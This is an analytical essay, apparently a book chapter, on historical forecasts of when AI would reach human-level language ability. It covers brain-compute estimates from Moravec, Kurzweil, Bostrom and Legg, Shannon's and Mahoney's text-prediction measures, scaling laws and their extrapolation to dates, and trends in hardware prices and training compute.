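### Hanson's two objections

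The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, Hanson wrote, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the best computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that its power had also stood still. Hanson thought that AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a large parallel computer, before 1990.

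Moravec replied that some AI groups did have Connection Machines but got little from them. He had spent a sabbatical in 1992 trying to run his robot program on one with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, because the processors spent so long passing data to each other, and his desktop workstation already ran at 20 MIPS. AI as a whole had gone without real supercomputers mainly because it never had the money, and partly because McCarthy and others had taught their students that they didn't need them.

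Moravec accepted that pooling computers would have helped. Moving the computers from 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have given each remaining site a hundred times the power. At one doubling a year, that increase would otherwise have taken about seven years. But he thought the political reaction would have cut the field's funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that each remaining site would still have had ten times the power, so pooling seemed worthwhile even by Moravec's reasoning.

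Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each use a computer that costs the same. The computers start at 100 MIPS and double in power each year at the same price, so they reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funder keeps fewer researchers and gives them the others' computers, the survivors reach the target earlier:

| Researchers kept | Computing power each | Year they reach 100 million MIPS |
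|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 |

He left out the money saved on salaries, which would bring the last date forward by about another year. He didn't think the last plan would work, though, because ten people could not do enough trial and error in 14 years. He wrote that research depended partly on luck, and that luck depended on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials success required and how that number depended on researchers and computers. Neither could supply those figures, so the seven years measure only how much earlier the hardware would have been ready.

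Hanson's second objection bears more directly on language. Progress had followed computer speed in fields such as chess, vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much processing. Those researchers had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, where faster computers gave no obvious help. Bar-Hillel had seen translation this way, and Lenat built Cyc on the same view.

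Moravec said the founders of AI had made a giant mistake in trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence was unconscious, and that reproducing it would take trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up the collection of that knowledge. Moravec conceded only that other limits would appear in extreme cases, such as if a few researchers were suddenly given enormous computers.

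Language models settled most of this dispute in Moravec's favour, because acquiring the knowledge from text took enormous processing power. But Hanson had found the weak point in Moravec's calculation, which estimated how much computing a brain does while it works but not what it would take to learn what the brain knows.

### Kurzweil and his bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method but counted connections between neurons. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected personal computers to reach this speed around 2020. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he traced his best-known forecast, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, to the same book.

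Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet against Kurzweil in 2002, with $20,000 at stake for charity. The rules, in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are stricter than those of any experiment so far. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by typed message, for two hours per candidate, for a total of 24 hours of interviews in each trial. A committee chooses the judges and the human candidates. Its members are Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, and a neutral third person they choose together.

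To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. This ranking rule is harsher than it looks, because if the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet it only 56% of the time. Each session includes at least three trials, which could help Kurzweil, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

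Kurzweil has not claimed an easy victory in his bet. In 2014 competition organisers announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian teenager, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil rejected the claim, published his own conversation with the program and predicted a long period of doubtful announcements. The three-party results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 don't decide the bet either, because those conversations lasted fifteen minutes at most.

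Barnett (2020) posted the bet on the forecasting website Metaculus as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025 the question was still open, and 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. His 2029 date was about four years too late if judged by the shorter three-party test.

### Bostrom and Legg

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more willing than Moravec to count expensive machines. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. He expected the leading computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Both hardware forecasts were right. BlueGene/L passed the lower figure in 2005, and Summit, an American supercomputer, passed the upper one in 2018. His main forecast was that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third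 of the 21st century. Superhuman AI is a much higher standard than language-level capability, and the forecast has until about 2033 to come true.

Bostrom, like Kurzweil, expected progress in understanding the brain to help programmers write the software. The general idea of a neural network came from biology, but nobody built language models by working out how the brain handles language.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, is the best-known forecaster to take up Kurzweil's argument. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He also described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, which peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. This curve doesn't quite match the dates he gave. Measured from 2011, its median is 2027 and its 10% and 90% points are about 2021 and 2036,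 a much narrower range than 2018 to 2050.

Legg explained his reasoning on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. Reading Kurzweil's book had convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Methods that could use more of both would therefore become steadily more valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Better methods would in turn make data and computers more valuable and attract further investment. He estimated from these trends that developers would become able in the 2020s to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected major advances to begin then.

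Legg's argument comes closer to what happened than Moravec's, because it is about training. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for seventy years would take in about 770 million words. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly 300 times as much text. Legg's test does not give an exact date, since a lifetime also includes everything a person sees and touches, but the amount of training it measures did matter for language.

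In 2011 he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By 2019 researchers had separate programs for each ability. DeepMind's Gato combined most of them in one model in 2022, about three years later than he expected.

Legg has hardly changed his date since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his current target as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people do. He gave it a 50% chance by 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. The target covers far more than language, so the success of language models does not show that this forecast was right.

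The agreement between Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and Legg's of 2028 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two were not fully independent. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had first made his forecast more than twenty years earlier, after reading Kurzweil's book.

### Running GPT-3 and training it

A computer as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^14 operations a second, could in principle generate text with GPT-3 much faster than anyone reads. The model needs 3.5 × 10^11 operations per token, so the computer could produce nearly 300 tokens a second.

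Training GPT-3, however, took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. At 10^14 operations a second, the $1,000 computer would need 3.1 × 10^9 seconds, or about 100 years, to complete them.

The date when Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, became available depends on which operations count. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card released in 2020, could do about 1.2 × 10^14 operations a second on the low-precision matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. On ordinary floating-point arithmetic it reached only 3 × 10^13, and the RTX 5080, a $999 card from 2025, reached only about 5.6 × 10^13. Moravec was counting general instructions, which include comparing two values or jumping to another part of a program. Graphics cards are fast because they do the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Desktop processors are closer to the kind of computer he meant,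 and in 2020 those in this price range ran at less than 1 million MIPS, under a hundredth of his target.

Moravec's hardware forecast was running well behind schedule by his own measure, but it came true at the start of the 2020s by the measure that matters for language models. The card also had only 10 gigabytes of memory, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so even running the model would have taken dozens of cards.

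Moravec recognized that training might need a bigger machine. His essay suggests that robot makers would train their programs on factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, and then copy the results into every robot they sold. A computer with 1,000 times his figure for the brain's power would take 36 days to train GPT-3, which is a realistic length for a training run, but he did not use this larger machine to work out his date.

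It also undermines Moravec's reason for ignoring supercomputers. A $20 million machine is a bad bargain if it produces one artificial person, but if it produces a program for a million customers, it costs $20 per customer. David Villa, another commentator, asked why nobody would pay for a supercomputer at least to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec replied that the project would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people expected it to pay off. He allowed that "Microsoft or someone else" might one day give its researchers much more computing power, and OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft supplied.

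### How much was luck

Moravec's date was good largely because two errors offset each other. He left out the computation needed for training, which made human-level software look easier to produce than it was. He also assumed that nobody would use a machine costing much more than $1,000, but companies were willing to spend millions of dollars on a single training run. Training GPT-3 in a month takes about 1,200 times the computing speed he allowed for, which a developer can buy by spending more than 1,200 times his budget. He gave no reason to expect the two errors to be similar in size.

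Changing either of his main assumptions would have made the forecast wrong. If he had kept his figure for the brain but used a supercomputer instead of a $1,000 machine, the forecast would have been 2005, when BlueGene/L could have matched a brain but no program could hold a conversation. With Sandberg's higher figure for the brain, supercomputers reached the target in 2011 and $1,000 computers still have not. The method deserves little credit for producing one good date, because its answers range from 2005 to some time after 2026, depending on choices that nobody could settle in 1998.

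Moravec's broader claims were unpopular in 1998 but turned out to be right about language. He said that processing power was holding AI back, that programs would increasingly learn instead of following hand-written rules, and that scale mattered more than most of his colleagues believed. Gwern regards GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence for the outlook that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg shared. That is a fair judgement of their view of how AI would develop, but GPT-3 does little to support the arithmetic behind their dates. Legg's argument depended least on luck because it was about when there would be enough computing power and data to learn from, although he never published a calculation that anyone could check.

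## Forecasts from how well machines predict text

Legg expected more data and computing power to improve AI, but he had no measure of how much. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* had provided one for language in 1951. It showed how to score a person's or a machine's knowledge of English by how well they predict the next letter. A forecaster can give people and machines the same test, plot the machines' scores over time, and estimate when they will reach the human level.

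### Shannon's guessing game

Predicting text takes several kinds of knowledge. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) gives the example of a reader finishing "roses are r...". Spelling suggests a vowel after the r, grammar suggests an adjective, and the meaning of "roses" suggests a colour. A reader who knows something about roses then predicts "red".

A predictor's score for each letter is log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the letter that actually came next. The score is 0 bits if the predictor was certain and correct, 1 bit if p was 1/2 and 3 bits if p was 1/8. If a predictor gives the right letters in a four-letter word probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1 and 1, its score for the word is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits, or 1 bit per letter. The predictor's loss is its average score per letter over a long text, and its perplexity is 2 raised to the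 power of the loss, so a loss of 1 bit per letter gives a perplexity of 2. The entropy of a language is the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve.

Shannon used an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. Someone who knew nothing about English would need 4.76 bits per character. Knowing letter frequencies reduces this to 4.03, letter-pair frequencies to 3.32, and word frequencies to 2.14. He had no tables for longer stretches of text, so he used a person instead, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has absorbed its statistics.

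Shannon had a subject read part of a passage and guess the next character until they got it right, and he recorded the number of guesses. In one test of 100 trials, the subject saw 100 characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson before each guess. The first guess was right 80 times and the second 7 times, and the hardest character took 14 guesses.

These counts don't reveal the exact probabilities in the subject's head, but they do limit the entropy H. If p_r is the share of characters that took r guesses, then:

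Σ r(p_r − p_(r+1)) log2 r ≤ H ≤ Σ p_r log2(1/p_r)

For the upper limit, the 80 first guesses contribute 0.80 × log2(1/0.80) = 0.258 bits, the 7 second guesses contribute 0.269, and the rest contribute 0.716, for a total of 1.24 bits. The same counts give a lower limit of 0.65. Shannon smoothed out some of the chance variation and settled on 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

This range is too wide to be a good target for a forecast, and it came from a single subject. Thomas Cover and Roger King tried to narrow it in 1978 by having people bet on the next letter, which reveals probabilities directly. Individuals scored between 1.3 and 1.7 bits, and their combined bets scored 1.3. But people tend to bet too much on unlikely outcomes, which makes the result too high. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney had a program play Shannon's game so that he could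 compare the game's upper and lower limits with the program's true score. As the program improved, its score moved towards the lower limit. He concluded that the entropy of English was 1.1 bits or less.

### Compression as a test of AI

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, proposed using text prediction to decide when a machine had achieved AI. A program that compresses text gives short codes to likely passages and long codes to unlikely ones. The best code for a passage with probability p takes about log2(1/p) bits, so the size of the compressed file measures how well the program predicted the whole text. Anyone can check this measurement without relying on judges.

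Mahoney argued that this test was stricter than Turing's. A machine that predicted exactly how likely people were to give each reply could choose its own replies with those probabilities, and no judge could tell it from a person. But a machine can also fool a judge without matching human probabilities, for instance by always giving the most likely reply. His argument shows that perfect prediction is enough to pass the Turing test, but a practical test needs a passing score short of perfection, and the argument doesn't show that any such score is enough.

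He set the pass mark at 1.3 bits per character. The best compression program he tried averaged 1.87 on three books, which seemed well short of the mark. However, his later work on Shannon's game acknowledged that in 1996 the speech researcher Ronald Rosenfeld had reported a model that scored 1.22. That model could not hold a conversation. GPT-2 scored 0.98 in 2019 on a Wikipedia extract that used Shannon's 27 characters. The scores are not strictly comparable because the texts differed, but a pass mark of 1.3 would date AI to 1996, and one of 1.0 would date it to 2019.

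In 2006 Mahoney started a public contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, he explained that a person takes in roughly a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. At 1 bit per character, that compresses to about 10^9 bits. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had estimated in 1986 that people hold about 10^9 bits in long-term memory, and Turing had suggested the same figure for his machine. In practice, good compressors needed 10 to 50 times as much memory as the compressed file.

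Mahoney gave no figure for computing power in that essay, but his other estimates imply one. At 16 bits per parameter, 10 to 50 billion bits hold about 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. A gigabyte of text is around 250 million tokens. Training such a model once on that text would take between 10^18 and 5 × 10^18 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule.

| | Mahoney's estimates | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 GB | 40 GB, read several times | about 1,200 GB |
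| Size of model | 1 to 6 GB | 3 GB | 350 GB |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^18 to 5 × 10^18 | about 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^23 |

GPT-2 was about the size he expected, but it took at least 200 times as much computation as he had estimated because it was trained on far more text. GPT-3 exceeded all his estimates. People seem to learn language from much less text than these models do, so a human lifetime was a poor guide to how much text a machine would need.

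He also thought that a larger collection of text would produce worse models, because a program could count how often each sentence appeared instead of learning grammar and meaning. Larger collections produced better models instead. Even an enormous collection contains few exact repeats of any long sentence, so a program that only counts sentences soon runs out of examples, and a larger model trained on more text does better by learning general patterns. His contest could not have shown this, because its rules add the size of the program to the size of the compressed file, so no one could win with a 350-gigabyte model on a one-gigabyte text.

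He was right about the method, though. He cited Cyc's 22 years of hand-coding as evidence that programs would have to learn language from text, and he expected that they could learn from writing any knowledge that a written test could cover.

### Scaling laws

Until 2020, forecasters could measure a model's loss but had no reliable way to say how much a bigger computer would reduce it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found a formula. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and fitted a curve to the results:

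L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

L is the loss per token in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms and equal to 1.44 bits. N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that only convert tokens to and from numbers), and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments: N_c = 6.4 × 10^13, D_c = 1.8 × 10^13, α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103.

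Because the exponents are small, large increases in scale bring steady but small reductions in loss. With unlimited text, doubling the size of the model reduces the loss by about 5%. This team, from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a larger model and only a little for more text. OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3, and the model's loss was close to the curve.

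Researchers at DeepMind disagreed about the best split. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and fitted a different formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens, but N now counts all parameters. E = 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, so it estimates the entropy of the text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the loss added by limited training text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

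For GPT-3, N is 175 billion and D is 300 billion:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(1.75 × 10^11)^0.34 + 410.7/(3 × 10^11)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

GPT-3's penalty for too little text is four times its penalty for too small a model, so it was much larger than it needed to be. By the same formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens also has a loss of 2.00 (1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17). Training it takes 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion, or about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took.

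The threefold saving is probably too high. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered data from DeepMind's published graphs and found that the constants did not fit the data well. Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. These give GPT-3 almost the same loss, 2.01, but the least compute that reaches that loss is now 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with about 41 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. That is a saving of about 40%. Two sets of constants can therefore predict nearly the same loss for an existing model but different losses for another, and the difference grows as forecasters extrapolate further.

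### From a loss to a date

To get a date from a scaling law, a forecaster chooses a target loss, calculates the compute needed to reach it and estimates when someone will be able to afford that compute. Gwern made this calculation in a footnote soon after GPT-3 appeared. He was mainly arguing for the scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour just by training larger versions on more data.

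He used a curve from the GPT-3 paper, L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and C is training compute in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. He guessed from the few available comparisons that people's loss is about half of GPT-3's, so he set the human level at 0.86. The curve reaches that level at 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

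Gwern gave two dates for this. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, one would be big enough in 2027. The second date was 2038, when the run would cost about $1 billion, down from about $10 trillion in 2020, if the cost of a given performance halved every 16 months. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, and it was much too pessimistic about language. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that GPT-4 used around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

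The main problem was the human target, which he put elsewhere in the essay at about 0.7 bits per character. GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, or roughly 0.6 bits per character at about four characters per token. By this measure GPT-3 had already overtaken people, which agrees with later experiments in which people predicted web text worse than GPT-2 did. The test was supposed to show when machines would match people at language, but machines overtook people on it years before they could write a competent essay.

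Lukas Finnveden extrapolated scores on tasks instead of using the human target. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), he plotted benchmark scores against loss for the eight models in the GPT-3 paper, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. He then extended the trends and used the scaling laws to convert loss into compute. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and more likely five or six if developers only built larger versions of the same model. After allowing for better methods and five to ten years of falling hardware prices, he expected a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion.

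This was also too cautious. Finnveden wrote that he would be somewhat surprised if 100 times GPT-3's compute were enough. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much and scored 95% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and 96% on a set of difficult school science questions, compared with GPT-3's 79% and 52%. It did less well on some other tests, including one on working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 88%. But OpenAI had also improved its data and training methods, so his estimate for scaling alone may have been closer to the truth than this comparison suggests.

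In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published a third method, the direct approach, at Epoch AI. They asked how much of a model's writing a judge would have to read to tell it from a person's. In Hoffmann's formula, the loss above E, or excess loss, measures how far the model's predictions differ from the true probabilities. Each token gives an ideal judge that much evidence, on average, that the writer is a machine. GPT-3's excess loss is 0.31 nats, and reaching odds of ten to one takes ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so an ideal judge would need about seven tokens.

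Real judges are far less perceptive, so Barnett and Besiroglu estimated how many times more text a person would need to tell the model's work from a human's. They reasoned that a model could do the job of writing scientific papers if a person could not make that distinction over the length of a paper. They treated their estimate of the compute required as an upper limit, because a method that needs less compute might work first. Combining this limit with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, they arrived at a median of 2033 for transformative AI.

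The same reasoning can produce a far more distant date. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* points out that halving the excess loss doubles the time a model can survive a judge's questions. Under Hoffmann's constants, each halving takes about 90 times as much compute, even with the best balance of model size and training text. On that basis, scaling up a GPT until its papers could pass peer review would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. That estimate assumes developers keep building the same kind of model, while Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for better ones.

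The direct approach sets a higher standard than ordinary conversation requires. A chatbot has to write plausible replies, but it doesn't need to reproduce the full range of things people might write. The chat models that pass Turing tests have been tuned for helpfulness, which usually makes them worse at predicting ordinary web text. Mahoney described this possibility in 1999, when he noted that a machine could fool a judge by favouring the most likely replies.

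### Which abilities come with a lower loss

All these methods depend on a link between loss and useful abilities that scaling laws do not provide. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict, so a rare but important ability hardly affects it. Gwern compared a model that chooses "he" or "she" at random with one that always picks the pronoun that fits. Any human reader would notice the difference, yet the second model's loss is lower by less than 0.02 bits per character.

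He also thought that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he was comparing a figure in bits with one in nats. In nats, the loss fell by a quarter, from about 2.30 to 1.73. This modest drop came with the ability to learn new tasks from examples in the prompt, which nobody had predicted. He noted that by December 2020 almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly what models ten or a hundred times as large would be able to do.

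*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected many cases of sudden improvement. On three-digit addition and similar sums, for example, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. If abilities generally appear this way, results from small models can't be used to forecast what large ones will do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score for whole answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The model improves steadily, but a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers shows a leap. This explanation helps forecasters who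 can measure the underlying skill in small models. It helps less in predicting when a model will be useful, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

A language model's average score over many tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen used results from smaller models to predict the scores of models with ten times the compute. His predictions of the average score on a set of difficult tasks were off by 6 percentage points on average. His predictions for individual tasks were typically off by 18 points, which made them better than guesses but often not accurate enough to distinguish a mediocre performance from a good one.

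OpenAI had similar results with GPT-4. Before training finished, the company accurately predicted the model's loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on a selection of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth. But on one test of judging past decisions, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend. Forecasters in 2020 could thus predict general improvement well, but they had little basis for saying which year a model would be able to translate a novel or write a sound essay.

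### The loss record in 2026

Developers rarely publish their models' losses, so most outside forecasters have had to infer them from formulas. But in November, OpenAI's chief scientist released a record of the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress, and his case for it is close to Mahoney's. He described modern AI as mainly training a compressor on a very large collection of data, with other techniques making use of the resulting intelligence.

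The record covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, before any tuning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. By these lines, the loss fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the previous three or four years.

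The steep line may simply show OpenAI catching up. gw, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had struggled for two years to train larger base models and then solved the problem. In gw's account, a model released around March 2026 combined two years of delayed research, and the next ones could quickly use computing power that OpenAI had already acquired. If so, the pace should drop again. Thirteen models from one developer are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

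The record gives more evidence that loss and ability are only loosely connected. Between 2022 and 2025, when the loss was falling slowly, models went from the level of GPT-3.5 to passing the three-party Turing test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on an index of capability.

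Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training, but warned that it does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds.

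Comparisons between companies are harder still, because a model better predicts text that resembles its training data. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, had to compare models trained on collections of text from different years by their scores on ten benchmarks. Comparing their losses on any one text would have been misleading. OpenAI measured its loss on its own computer code, so its record does not directly measure how well the models predict ordinary prose.

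Even one company's steady trend did not reliably predict its later results. Someone who extended OpenAI's trend from 2022 through early 2026 would have expected the loss reached in November 2026 to arrive around mid-2031.

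## How forecasters projected hardware prices and spending

A scaling law gives the compute that a model needs, but the date also depends on when a developer will pay for it. Forecasters usually split this problem with an identity:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Companies choose how much to spend, while FLOP per dollar depends mostly on chip makers, so forecasters can project the two separately and multiply the results.

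A calculation in MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) shows how this works. An Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI, rents for about $1.50 an hour and has a top speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. In practice it does useful arithmetic at about 40% of that speed, so one dollar buys:

0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 3,600 / 1.50 = 9.5 × 10^17 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP, roughly what a leading model takes, therefore costs about $105 million.

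If the chip's utilisation fell from 40% to 20%, the same training run would cost twice as much. Epoch AI left utilisation out when it divided the growth in training compute among its causes, because the trend in utilisation was small and based on few models.

When a developer owns its chips, estimates of compute need to be corrected for training time, since a cluster does twice as much arithmetic in six months as in three. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and on current trends the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027.

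### What a dollar buys

To measure price-performance, forecasters list chips with their speeds, prices and release dates, and fit a trend to speed per dollar. The result depends heavily on which years they include. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) noted that the price of computing had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run (a factor of 1.8 per year), but that at the recent rate a tenfold fall would take 12 years (a factor of 1.2 per year).

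Estimates of how quickly computing gets cheaper also depend on the type of arithmetic measured. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.4 times, which covers only arithmetic on 32-bit numbers and leaves out the gains from less precise arithmetic. In Georgetown University's *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) compared the cloud prices of two Nvidia chips, the V100 from 2017 and the A100 from 2020. At 32 bits, a dollar bought only 5% more arithmetic on the A100. But by using less precise numbers, Nvidia's newest processors at the time could train models two to three times faster than in 2017.

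The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is that hardware price-performance has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year because chips were scarce.

### What a training run costs

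Developers rarely publish training costs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated them for 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. In their preferred measure, the chip cost of a training run is only the value the chips lose during the run. At a depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude (about 28%) a year, a three-month run on new chips costs about 8% of their purchase price, plus electricity.

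By this measure GPT-4 cost $40 million, which covers only what the training run used up. The hardware, which had to be bought before the run could start, cost about $800 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are typically about twice the first figure. None of these figures includes researchers' pay or the experiments before the final run. Those experiments can raise total compute to as much as four times that of the final run.

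The estimated cost of a leading training run grew by a factor of 2.4 per year from 2016. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

### How fast training compute grew

Forecasters can also measure training compute directly. The study that drew most attention to it was OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which the company first published in May 2018 as *AI and Compute*. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. Where they could, they counted the operations in the model. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, this gives:

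2 chips × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

Counting the operations gives 4.7 × 10^17, so the two methods agree well.

Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 11.5-fold each year. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Better chips explained part of this growth, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The largest runs still used hardware costing less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so it seemed the trend could continue for several years.

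Ryan Carey replied two months later that nobody could pay for this growth much longer. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and calculated that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even with hardware getting cheaper. He set the limit for a technology company at $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. He set the American government's limit at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach the company limit in about four years and the government limit in five or six. An error in his formula makes these dates a few months too late, but this hardly affects his argument.

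Carey also estimated how soon such a trend would provide enough computation to run a brain-sized computer for an eighteen-year childhood, the learning that Moravec had left out. At the median published estimate of the brain's speed, this would take about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which the trend would reach within three and a half years. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, seven years after Carey wrote. GPT-4 had already reached an ordinary literate standard with about a thirtieth of Carey's figure.

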